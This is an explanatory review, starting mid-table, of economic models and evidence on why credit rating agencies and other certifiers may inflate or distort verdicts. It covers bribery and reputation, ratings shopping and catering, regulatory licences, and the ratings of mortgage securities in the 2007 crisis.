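| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 7.5 |

Fees of 0.10 and 0.40 bring in the same income, but the certifier finds it harder to stay honest at 0.10. At the higher fee, some fairly good sellers go without a certificate, so uncertified goods fetch a better price and their owners gain less from a false grade. For the same reason, the fee that makes honesty easiest is about 0.29, slightly above the most profitable fee of 0.25. A monopolist that puts too little weight on the future may have to charge more than it would like, because buyers would not believe it at a lower fee. The difference between 5.8 and 6 periods is small, however, so the more practical lesson is that certification is hard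 to trust when the fee is low.

Competition makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers each charge 1/4 and share the work equally, each earns half as much per period but is offered the same bribe, so it stays honest only if its future business is worth twelve periods of its own income instead of six. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it at a lower price than several could. In his model, price competition ends with a single certifier charging the lowest fee at which buyers still believe it.

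The same reasoning explains why sellers hire a certifier when they could build their own reputations. A certifier with many clients risks its income from all of them each time it lies, but collects only one client's bribe. Suppose sellers take turns bringing a good to market. Under Strausz's formulas, if there are three or more sellers, an outside certifier can be honest in some cases where no seller could credibly vouch for its own goods. With only one or two, the sellers can do at least as well without a certifier.

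The auditor Arthur Andersen certified the false accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly in return for lucrative work of other kinds. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then required American firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz objects that this reduces the future income an auditor keeps by staying honest, and so may make bribery more tempting. Whether it does depends on why an auditor would lose the consulting work. The income belongs in *L* and supports honesty if the auditor would lose it only after a scandal, but it belongs in *f* if the auditor would lose it by refusing to approve bad accounts.

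### Honest but vague

Monopoly profits can therefore keep a certifier honest. But Lizzeri showed that a monopolist may also earn the most by selling a blank certificate. No seller needs to offer a bribe for one, so the certifier has no temptation to lie, but buyers learn nothing from the certificate. A regulator that brings in competitors to get more informative grades also cuts the profits that make those grades believable.

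Pollrich and Wagner study a certifier that can blur its grades, in a market where sellers first decide how much to invest in quality. A seller will pay at most the difference in value between a false certificate and the true one. Suppose a good product is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of products are good. With exact grades, the seller of a bad product would pay up to 100 for a false certificate. Now suppose the certifier gives its top certificate to only half of the good products, chosen at random, and a second certificate to everything else. A third of the products with the second certificate are good, so they sell for 33, and the largest bribe falls to 67.

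Pollrich and Wagner find that a certifier that values its future highly enough can publish exact grades honestly, and that these earn it the most. If it values the future somewhat less, only vague grades are credible. In that case, a ban on vague grades could leave buyers with no certificate they can believe, particularly in industries where certifiers earn little.

Pagano and Volpin reach nearly the opposite conclusion about bond ratings. They argue that broad grades leave more room for collusion, because a friendly agency can show an issuer how to design a security that only just reaches a given grade. Too many securities then sit at the risky end of each grade. The two arguments are compatible if the incentive to collude depends on how much more the next grade is worth. Pollrich and Wagner's blurring narrows the price gap between certificates. A letter scale can have broad grades and still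 have large differences in value between them, so an issuer whose bond falls just short of AAA may gain a great deal from a little leniency.

### Buyers who take the verdict at face value

In Lizzeri's market, nobody could profit for long by inflating grades, because buyers would work out what the grades were worth and pay accordingly. Bolton and colleagues model a market in which only some buyers do this. "Sophisticated" investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore a rating when they can see that the agency would have inflated it, while "trusting" investors take every rating at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a hedge fund is likely to be sophisticated because its income depends heavily on its returns, whereas a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has less reason to check.

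An agency can earn more from inflating a rating when more investors trust ratings. Suppose an issuer without a rating can raise $80 from every investor. With a top rating it can charge more and raise $100 from each investor who believes the rating, but nothing from the others. If 85 per cent of investors are trusting, the rated issue raises an average of $85 per investor, so the issuer would pay the agency up to $5 per investor for an inflated rating. If 95 per cent are trusting, it would pay up to $15. An agency that expects to lose $10 per investor from exposure would rate honestly in the first market and inflate in the second. If fewer than 80 per cent of investors were trusting, an inflated rating would earn the agency nothing.

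Sophisticated investors protect themselves by not buying, but this does not protect anyone else. As long as there are enough trusting investors, the issuer can do without the rest. Trusting investors then buy more than they would if they knew the truth, and Bolton and his co-authors calculate that investors, issuers and the agency together are worse off than if there were no agency.

More accurate tests do not necessarily discourage a rating agency from inflating its ratings. If the tests improve, a bond that fails them is more likely to be bad, so an agency that lies about it is more likely to be exposed. But trusting investors also pay more for a good rating from an accurate agency, so the agency earns more by lying. In the model, either effect can be larger.

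This division of investors into two kinds is crude, and the model assumes the cost of a lost reputation rather than deriving it. But it does explain how a great many buyers could overpay at the same time, which Lizzeri's model could not. Pagano and Volpin give two other reasons why an issuer might profit from an inflated rating even if nobody believes it. Regulations may force investors to buy highly rated bonds when these are scarce, or money managers may have their own reasons for taking risks, even when the price is too high. From outside, these buyers look the same as those who believe the rating, since they all pay AAA prices for bonds that do not deserve them.

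### Complex products and boom years

The size of *L* relative to *f* also depends on what else the certifier sells. Suppose an agency earns 10 a year from rating ordinary corporate bonds and 2 from rating complex securities that outsiders find hard to check, and a scandal in one business would lose it customers in the other. If it inflates its ratings of the complex securities, it gains in proportion to the 2 but risks all 12. If the complex business grows to 10, the agency gains five times as much from inflating but risks less than twice as much.

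Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where investors are never sure whether an agency is honest by nature or behaving well for now. Concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if it earns enough from sources other than complex products. Once these products supply most of its income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough. An agency may therefore spend years building trust with accurate ratings and then exploit that trust by inflating them. By 2006, structured products supplied nearly half of Moody's revenue.

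On this account, an agency's long record of accuracy is weaker evidence about its next rating than it appears, because the agency may have earned that record by rating simpler products or in years when it was still building its reputation.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, ask when an agency will spend money to make its ratings accurate. In their model, the agency chooses how much to pay its analysts, not whether to lie about particular bonds, and better analysts mistake fewer bad bonds for good ones. The agency earns a fee only for a good rating, and it loses all its future business if a bond it rated good defaults.

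The inflation condition takes a new form here. When an analyst recognises a bad bond, the agency gives up the fee *f* but avoids an expected loss of *q* × *L*, where *q* is now the chance that the bond would have defaulted. If *f* = 1, *L* = 20 and bad bonds default 20 per cent of the time, recognising one is worth 3 to the agency. If a boom lowers the default rate to 8 per cent and raises the fee to 1.2, recognising one is worth only 0.4, so the agency has much less reason to pay for good analysts. Booms also make good analysts more expensive, because banks compete to hire them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro therefore expect ratings to be least accurate in booms.

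Their result depends on how long the boom will last. If fees rise permanently, the agency has more to gain from carelessness today but also more future income to protect, so the overall effect could go either way. A temporary boom raises the gain from carelessness but leaves future income much the same. The result is therefore strongest when the agency expects a recession soon, and weaker when booms and recessions tend to persist. An agency that expected the housing boom to continue would have had more reason to be careful than one that expected it to end soon.

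An S&P employee complained in an internal email from October 2006 of "our severe understaffing situation", while noting that revenue showed no sign of it. This is what one would expect under this model near the top of a boom, though one email proves little about an entire agency.

An agency of this kind does not inflate its ratings in the strict sense, because each rating matches the evidence its analysts have. The errors are honest, but the agency has chosen to allow more of them. A regulator would find no lies in its files and would do better to examine its budget and staffing.

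### When a rule rewards the certificate

So far, a certificate has been valuable to a seller only because of what buyers believe about it, but regulation can make it valuable regardless of those beliefs. Suppose a rule requires a bank to fund at least $8 of every $100 of BBB bonds with its shareholders' money, but only $1.60 of every $100 of AAA bonds. If shareholders' money costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, a AAA rating saves the bank 64 cents a year on each $100. The bank would share some of that saving with the issuer to get AAA bonds, even if it thought the rating was worthless as a forecast.

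The regulatory licence is the value a certificate has because a rule requires or rewards it, regardless of what it tells buyers. The idea owes much to the law professor Frank Partnoy, who argued in the 1990s that rating agencies had come to sell favourable regulatory treatment more than information. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) compares the agencies to two American film critics known for their thumbs-up verdicts.

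A regulatory licence also removes a weakness in Lizzeri's blank certificate, which earned its full price only if buyers assumed the worst of any seller without one. If a rule penalises uncertified goods, sellers will pay for the certificate whatever buyers assume. Opp, Opp and Harris showed in a 2013 model that when the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, an agency profits most by gathering no information and rating everyone highly. Investors in the model know the ratings are uninformative but buy the bonds because the rule favours highly rated ones.

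The licence affects both sides of the inflation condition. It raises *f*, because issuers will pay more for a high grade. It may also lower *L*, because clients who need an approved rating cannot easily abandon a disgraced agency, especially if there are only two others. The honest agency in the first example had *f* = 1, *q* = 10 per cent and *L* = 20. If a rule guarantees it half of its future business whatever happens, *L* falls to 10 and the expected loss falls from 2 to 1, equal to *f*. Any increase in *f* then makes inflation profitable.

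It is usually hard to tell how much of a rating's value comes from regulation, because a better rating both helps a bond meet regulatory requirements and indicates to investors that it is safer. The SEC separated these two effects in February 2003, when it recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), whose ratings then began to count under rules on bond investment. This decision did not make the bonds any safer, and investors could already consult DBRS's opinions.

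Kisgen and Strahan, in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, compared firms' bond yields before and after the decision. A bond's yield is the annual return investors demand for holding it, so it reflects the firm's cost of borrowing. After DBRS gained recognition, a firm's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the other recognised agencies, or $390,000 a year on debt of $100 million.

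The effect came mainly from firms that DBRS rated more highly than the other agencies did. If the SEC's approval had simply persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, firms that it rated below the other agencies should have seen their yields rise by a similar amount. The effect was also larger for bonds near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where a single notch can decide whether a regulated investor may hold the bond. Both patterns fit the regulatory licence better than an improvement in DBRS's reputation. The test covers corporate bonds and a single agency, and it doesn't show that DBRS inflated its ratings. It does show that investors will pay for a rating's legal effect separately from its information, as Partnoy's argument assumes.

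Regulators may still do better to use ratings than to ignore them. In a model by Efing (2013), truthful ratings allow a regulator to restrain banks that take high risks without making all banks invest less. If banks and agencies collude, rules that ignore ratings work better. The best outcome in the model comes from keeping rules tied to ratings and disciplining the agencies, though that assumes the regulator can detect collusion.

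### How far reputation can be trusted

After 2007, rating agencies answered their critics by saying that deliberate leniency would have put their reputation at too much risk. This is a good argument, because an agency has little to sell except its credibility, and no single issuer's fee is worth much compared with the income from all the others. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) present a model in which issuers pay for ratings and reputation still keeps the ratings sound. They dispute the common view that issuer payment ruined the industry, and put more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. One distortion remains in their model, because an issuer need not disclose a rating it has bought.

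This view also has some historical support. Andersen lost its credibility after Enron and went bankrupt, much as Strausz's model would predict. Strausz also observes that documented cases of bribed certifiers are fairly rare. That is much less encouraging if buyers don't usually catch dishonest certifiers, because undetected bribes would not be documented.

But the argument holds only if each client is small, and the market for mortgage securities had a few very large ones. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the subprime RMBS deals, and 11 arrangers accounted for 92 per cent of the CDO deals. The average subprime arranger in that group brought in almost 7 per cent of the business. If an agency's future income is worth 20 and such a client threatens to leave, the agency stands to lose about 1.3 in future fees as well as the fee of 1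 for the current deal. Its gain from inflating the rating rises from 1 to 2.3, which exceeds the expected loss of 2 at a 10 per cent chance of exposure, so an agency that would be honest with a small client would inflate the rating for this one.

The argument also depends on buyers finding out about one false verdict before the certifier can issue many more. In Strausz's model, buyers learn the quality of each good before the next seller arrives. But mortgage securities last for years, and in a rising housing market even weak ones may keep paying. An agency that inflates thirty ratings before investors can check the first collects 30 in extra income and then loses 20, so it profits even if it is certain to be caught.

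Issuers choose the agency, and they may punish it for things other than lax ratings. All these models assume that investors punish a lax agency by refusing to buy what it rates, so that issuers stop hiring it. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker study what S&P did after a procedural mistake shut it out of a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages, which are loans on properties such as offices and shops. Most of these securities had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's standards with its rivals'. The mistake damaged S&P's reputation, which is supposed to make an agency more careful, but S&P became more lenient than its rivals and won back some of the business it had lost. The mistake was not rating inflation, so the case does not show how investors would have treated an agency they had caught lying.

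## How choosing among certifiers biases the published verdict

Even if every agency reports what it believes, published ratings can be too high, because the issuer may choose which ratings to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp model this practice, called ratings shopping, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, agencies make unbiased forecasts of an asset's value, but the issuer collects several and publishes the most favourable, and buyers do not allow for the selection.

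### The best of several honest verdicts

Suppose that each agency's verdict equals the truth plus an independent random error, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The higher of two verdicts equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, and the gap has a mean of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the higher verdict exceeds the truth by about 0.56σ on average. If σ is one notch, an issuer that asks two agencies and publishes the higher verdict gains a little over half a notch on average, even when both agencies report honestly.

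| Verdicts obtained | Average excess of the best over the truth | Chance that the best is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 99.9% |
| 27 | 2.0σ | almost 100% |

Each extra try adds less bias than the one before, because the best verdict so far becomes harder to beat. A bond issuer had only three large agencies to ask. The bottom rows matter more where it is easy to try many times, as when an AI developer enters many versions of a model on a leaderboard.

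A modest average bias can have a large effect at a cut-off such as AAA. If honest agencies each mistakenly give AAA to one in ten of the securities that fall short of it, and their errors are independent, an issuer that approaches three of them has a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one AAA for such a security.

These figures assume that the agencies' errors are independent. But agencies that use the same data and similar models will make many of the same mistakes, and an issuer gains nothing by choosing between ratings that are wrong in the same way. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all the agencies, the bias from shopping is half as large. The shared error remains, and more ratings from the same agencies would not reveal it.

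### Why complexity matters

Issuers had paid for ratings for decades, and until shortly before the crisis, upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore proposed that the growing complexity of the assets may have made this long-standing incentive start to matter.

Agencies that rate an ordinary company can work from the same published accounts, so their ratings should be close. If the standard deviation of their errors, σ, is a fifth of a notch, the higher of two ratings is on average only about a tenth of a notch too high, and both agencies will usually publish the same letter rating. If σ is two notches, as it might be for a CDO tranche, the higher of two ratings is on average 1.1 notches too high, and the highest of three is 1.7 notches too high.

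Complexity also gives more issuers a reason to shop for ratings. Suppose that each notch adds $100,000 to what trusting buyers pay and that an extra rating costs $50,000. A second rating brings in about $11,000 on average for the simple bond and about $113,000 for the CDO tranche, so only the CDO issuer has a reason to buy one.

Buyers do not necessarily overpay more as assets become more complex. A buyer may overlook that the issuer chose the better rating, yet still give ratings of complex assets less weight because they are known to be unreliable. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ across the market and rating errors have a standard deviation of σ, the usual statistical weight on a single rating is τ²/(τ² + σ²). When the issuer picks the better of two ratings, the average overpayment is 0.56σ times that weight. With τ = 1, the overpayment is 0.23 when σ is 0.5, rises to 0.28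 when σ is 1, and falls back to 0.23 when σ is 2. Shopping for ratings therefore harms buyers most when an asset is complex enough for agencies to disagree but not so complex that buyers give their ratings little weight.

### Whether buyers can correct for the selection

A buyer who knows that an issuer asked three agencies and published the best verdict can subtract 0.85σ from it to correct for the bias. The corrected figure has a typical error of 0.75σ, which is smaller than the error of a single honest verdict but larger than the 0.58σ error of the average of all three.

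Buyers have more trouble correcting for this bias if they don't know how many agencies each issuer asked. Suppose half of issuers ask one agency and half ask three. The best flat deduction is then 0.42σ, which leaves the shoppers' bonds overpriced by 0.42σ and the other bonds underpriced by the same amount. Buyers pay the right price on average, but issuers that asked only one agency get less for their bonds because others shopped around.

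Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, work out what happens when buyers understand the issuer's incentives completely. In the case they use as an illustration, a project costs 1 and returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four in ten projects are good. The issuer knows no more than anyone else at the start, and two honest agencies can each tell good from bad with 90 per cent accuracy. Under their formulas, a project is worth the following amounts:

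| Verdicts | Chance that the project is good | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.80 |
| One favourable | 86% | 1.71 |
| Two favourable | 98% | 1.96 |
| One of each | 40% | 0.80 |

If buyers can see which agencies the issuer approached, they assume that any missing verdict was bad, so by the unravelling argument the issuer publishes every rating it buys. It also stops after one rating, because a second would improve the investment decision by only 0.04 on average and cost 0.18 to produce.

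If buyers cannot see which certifiers the issuer approached, an issuer with one favourable verdict can buy a second in secret. The second verdict has a 79 per cent chance of being favourable too, in which case the price rises from 1.71 to 1.96. If it is unfavourable, the issuer hides it and still sells for 1.71. The second verdict is therefore worth about 0.20 to the issuer, nearly five times its value to society.

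Buyers foresee this and pay less for a project with only one published rating. In the outcome that Sangiorgi and Spatt plot, issuers with a favourable first verdict buy a second 68 per cent of the time. A project with a single favourable rating sells for 1.43 and fails 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1.71 and 14 per cent if nobody shopped. These projects are worth 1.43 on average, so buyers as a group do not overpay. But even with fully rational buyers, about 6 per cent of all projects go ahead with one good verdict and one hidden bad one, and each of those costs 1 and is worth 0.80.

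The agencies have no reason to end the secrecy about their clients. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that if each agency can choose whether to announce its clients, it gains by not doing so, because issuers will pay more for the option to hide a bad result. In the example, the agency with higher costs sells nothing when clients are announced, but can charge about 0.42 for a second opinion when they are kept secret. Issuers are also worse off under secrecy, since they cannot credibly promise not to shop for ratings.

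A rule requiring issuers to reveal every preliminary rating they obtain would solve the problem in this model. The SEC proposed one in autumn 2009 but did not adopt it. The rules that took effect in June 2015 require disclosure only after an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating.

Agencies can also prevent ratings shopping by publishing ratings that issuers did not request. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays. A company that dislikes its rating therefore cannot suppress it. In a model by Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), unsolicited ratings can make standards stricter, partly because an agency that publishes an unfavourable one shows investors that it resists inflating ratings. Arrangers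 of mortgage securities could still block a rating by withholding data, because the agencies could not rate these securities from public information.

Even in corporate bonds, issuers seem to shop for ratings and investors seem to correct for it. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated which agencies tended to rate each firm more generously and found that those agencies were more likely to rate its new bonds. The pattern was strongest for bonds with a single rating and for complex bonds. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with upward-biased ratings defaulted more often, but investors demanded higher yields on them.

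### When agencies match each other

In these models of shopping, an agency does not change its verdict to keep a client. In practice, an agency that hears a rival will be more generous can either lose the deal or relax its own standards. Relaxing them is called catering, a form of rating inflation.

Suppose one agency's analysis supports a AAA tranche of $75 million in a $100 million deal, and another agency's supports $80 million. An arranger who shops for ratings sells an $80 million tranche with one AAA rating, from the more lenient agency. If the stricter agency caters to the arranger by also approving $80 million, the arranger sells the same tranche with two AAA ratings. The two agencies then appear to agree, although one privately thought the tranche too large. Requiring the arranger to disclose every contact with an agency would not help buyers in this second case, because the arranger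 has hidden nothing.

Agencies were under strong pressure. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it tightened its standards. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, quote testimony to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission from Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team at Moody's that rated CDOs built from other securities. He said he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Bankers could also selectively tell one agency about a rival's preliminary findings, and for a small fee they could break off a contract and keep an unwelcome rating private.

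Shopping and catering have different implications for securities with a single rating. If issuers shop for ratings, a missing second rating is a bad sign, because the issuer may have sought one and been disappointed. If agencies cater to issuers, a second AAA adds no reassurance, since the agency may have given it only to match the first.

### What happened to securities with one rating

Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for shopping by comparing the original ratings of 30,499 tranches that went into 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 with the same tranches' ratings in January 2008. After allowing for the year of issue and the type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded, which is consistent with shopping. The raw figures show the opposite pattern: 12.8 per cent of tranches with one rating had been downgraded, compared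 with 16.2 per cent of those with two and 21.8 per cent of those with three. This may be because riskier or more complex securities needed more ratings.

Among tranches initially rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points, but in another version of the calculation it was 7.7 points and not statistically significant.

S&P was the sole rater of 70 per cent of the tranches with one rating, and those tranches were the most likely to be downgraded. Issuers might have preferred S&P because its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently, which made a pool look safer. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals had no rating from another agency.

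However, only about 6 per cent of the tranches had a single rating, while 86 per cent had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that most of the market was less prone to shopping. That conclusion may be too strong, because in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model issuers who shop still publish two ratings whenever both are good. Still, it's hard to blame the collapse mainly on shopping if most of the securities that failed had several agencies' approval.

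Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated about 85 per cent of those tranches by value. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3 per cent by value.

Investors behaved as though issuers were shopping for ratings, demanding about 0.05 percentage points more yield a year on CDOs that only one of the two agencies had rated. Using a slightly lower estimate of this premium, Griffin and colleagues reckon that a second AAA was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, roughly three times the fee. But the CDOs with only one rating turned out to be safer. By June 2010, their odds of having triggered the default conditions in their contracts were about 70 per cent lower than those of CDOs rated by both agencies, and still 63 per cent lower after adjusting for the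 yield at issue.

This contradicts the simple shopping story and fits catering better, but only 11 per cent of the deals had only one of the two main ratings, and those deals may have been unusual in other ways. Griffin and colleagues therefore also examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30 per cent on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57 per cent. When Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6 per cent of the deal, which is more than the entire size of some junior tranches.

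When their models disagreed, Moody's and S&P still reached the same ratings by departing from them. If Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche ten percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved one about seven points larger than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's approved one about 3.5 points larger than its own model allowed.

An agency might have had good reasons for these adjustments, such as a skilled manager or a safeguard that the model left out. S&P also tended to lower its figures towards Moody's when its own model was more generous. Fear of losing the client would not explain this. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers often designed deals around Moody's model, or that S&P used other information that happened to agree with it.

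Later downgrades make it less likely that the upward adjustments reflected real strengths. If they had, the CDOs that received them should have done no worse than others. Instead, an increase of one standard deviation in the adjustment raised the odds of a later downgrade by 93 per cent for S&P and by 32 to 42 per cent for Moody's. S&P also made deeper cuts than Moody's where it had originally judged the assets riskier, as though it had returned to its first opinion. Investors had received no extra yield for this added risk. The evidence is indirect, because Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct Moody's model, and they do not rule out other interpretations.

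The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 14 per cent of the RMBS tranches had a single rating but fewer than 1 per cent of the CDO tranches did, so their result provides little evidence about CDOs. The sample also ends in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Shopping may have affected the ratings of some mortgage securities that went into CDOs, but catering had more influence on the ratings of the CDOs themselves.

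### Whether more competition helps

Regulators and legislators had long called for more competition among rating agencies, and Becker and Milbourn used the growth of Fitch to study its effects. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and road transport. This variation let Becker and Milbourn compare Moody's and S&P's ratings across industries as Fitch grew.

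Where Fitch's share grew, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Shopping cannot easily explain why, across industries, a larger role for Fitch went with higher ratings from Moody's and S&P, because corporate issuers could add a Fitch rating but could not remove the other two. Some firms probably did shop in this limited way. In July 2005, a leading bond index run by Lehman Brothers switched from classifying each bond by the lower of two ratings to using the middle of three. A bond with BBB− from one agency and BB+ from the other could now escape the junk category if Fitch gave it BBB−. Becker and Milbourn found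 that the bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, as one would expect if disappointed issuers went to Fitch. But that is the opposite of the pattern across industries.

Their preferred explanation is reputation. An agency that expects to share future business with a strong rival has less to lose from issuing poor-quality ratings today, as in Strausz's model of bribery. They claim only that quality declined somewhat, not that the agencies set out to deceive anyone.

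Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already getting worse, rather than causing the decline. Against this, Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and company accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong. The causal claim remains open to challenge, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it for this reason in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Becker and Milbourn's study also covers only corporate bonds. Fitch was already well established in structured products, so a similar before-and-after comparison isn't possible there.

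These findings seem to contradict Lizzeri's result that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Sangiorgi and Spatt reach a similar result for a market where buyers can see every contact between issuers and certifiers. In that market, competition lowers fees and buyers learn every verdict the issuer obtains. But in both models certifiers are honest and the seller cannot profit by hiding a bad result. Each new certifier gives sellers another chance at a good result if they can hide the bad ones, and it puts pressure on every certifier to distort its verdicts if that is possible.

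The effect of competition also depends on who enters the market and who pays. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite evidence of good effects from competition among analysts who forecast company earnings. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can check their forecasts within months, whereas a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature.

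## Why the ratings of mortgage securities failed

Shopping and catering help explain why some mortgage securities got better ratings than others of similar risk. But the agencies usually agreed on the ratings of these securities, and those ratings were usually wrong. The agencies may have made honest mistakes in their models, published better ratings than their own analysis supported, or received false information about the loans from lenders and arrangers.

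Each explanation predicts different evidence. If the agencies followed models that turned out to be wrong, their ratings should match the models' results and the agencies' published standards. If they inflated ratings, the ratings should be better than the models allowed, and the securities they treated most generously should have performed worst. If the loan data were false, the misstatements should be large enough to account for the extra defaults. All three could be partly true, so the task is to estimate how much of the damage each one explains.

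### Correlation between defaults

Suppose a trust holds two loans of $1. Each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, in which case it pays nothing. The trust sells a junior tranche, which takes the first $1 of losses, and a senior tranche, which loses money only if both loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both loans default is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If the loans always default together, the chance is 10 per cent, and the senior tranche is no safer than a single loan.

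*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses this example to show why structured products are hard to rate. Between the two extremes, the chance that both loans default is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the defaults. The last column below shows the rating of a corporate bond with about the same chance of default over ten years, using the default rates in Fitch's CDO model.

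| Correlation (ρ) | Junior tranche fails | Senior tranche fails | Equivalent rating of senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | AA− |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% | BBB+ |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% | BBB− |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | BB+ (junk) |

An agency that assumed defaults were independent when their correlation was 0.2 would rate the senior tranche four notches too high, even if it judged each loan's risk correctly. Checking the average loss on the pool would not reveal the mistake, because higher correlation only moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one. The agencies had built their expertise by rating one company at a time, which did not require them to estimate correlations.

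The risk of a CDO also depends on the correlation between pools. Suppose two trusts each hold one loan from Florida and one from Nevada, and each loan has a 10 per cent chance of default. The two states' housing markets are independent, but loans in the same state always default together. Each trust's junior tranche fails if either of its loans defaults, which happens 19 per cent of the time. A CDO buys both junior tranches and issues its own senior tranche, which fails only if both of them fail. An agency that treats the trusts as unrelated will put the chance of that at 19 per cent of 19 per cent, or 3.6 per cent. The true figure is 19 per cent, nearly twice the risk of any of the original loans, because the two junior tranches always fail together.

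Coval and colleagues also simulated a larger case with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. In each pool, the senior 88 per cent qualified for AAA, and a mezzanine tranche that absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent qualified for the lowest investment grade. A CDO then bought the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided them at the same points. All but the bottom 6 per cent of the CDO qualified for AAA. The next table shows the ratings, without plus and minus signs, that these tranches would deserve if one assumption were wrong.

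| What turns out to be true | Senior tranche of an original pool | Mezzanine tranche of the CDO | Senior tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Chance of default is 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Chance of default is 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Chance of default is 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| Correlation is 0.4 | A | B | AAA |

If the chance of default is 10 per cent, the original senior tranche loses 0.01 per cent of its expected payoff, while the CDO's mezzanine tranche loses half. The simulation probably understates the danger for mortgage CDOs, because it assumes that the 40 pools are independent. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about three quarters of the holdings depended on mortgages made in 2005 and 2006, so a single fall in house prices would hit nearly all of them.

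Even if these risks had been estimated correctly, the ratings would have measured only how much an investor could expect to lose, not when. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so the senior tranche fails mainly in a severe recession, when investors can least afford the loss. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should therefore have demanded a much higher yield on such a tranche than on a corporate bond with the same rating.

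### A mistake about house prices

The agencies blamed the housing market. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, said that S&P had used data going back to the Great Depression and assumed that house prices would fall somewhat, but not as steeply as they did. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports that Moody's projected house prices from interest rates and recent price growth. Such a model tends to project more growth in the middle of a boom.

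Other well-informed people seem to have made the same mistake. *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (Atlanta Fed, 2013), by the Federal Reserve economists Willen, Foote and Gerardi, cites a forecast that Lehman Brothers analysts published in August 2005. In its "meltdown" scenario, house prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years and subprime deals lost about 17 per cent. Prices actually fell by 10 per cent a year, and by 2013 the expected losses on deals from that period were about 23 per cent. The analysts understood fairly well what falling prices would do to subprime loans, but investors thought a fall of that size was unlikely.

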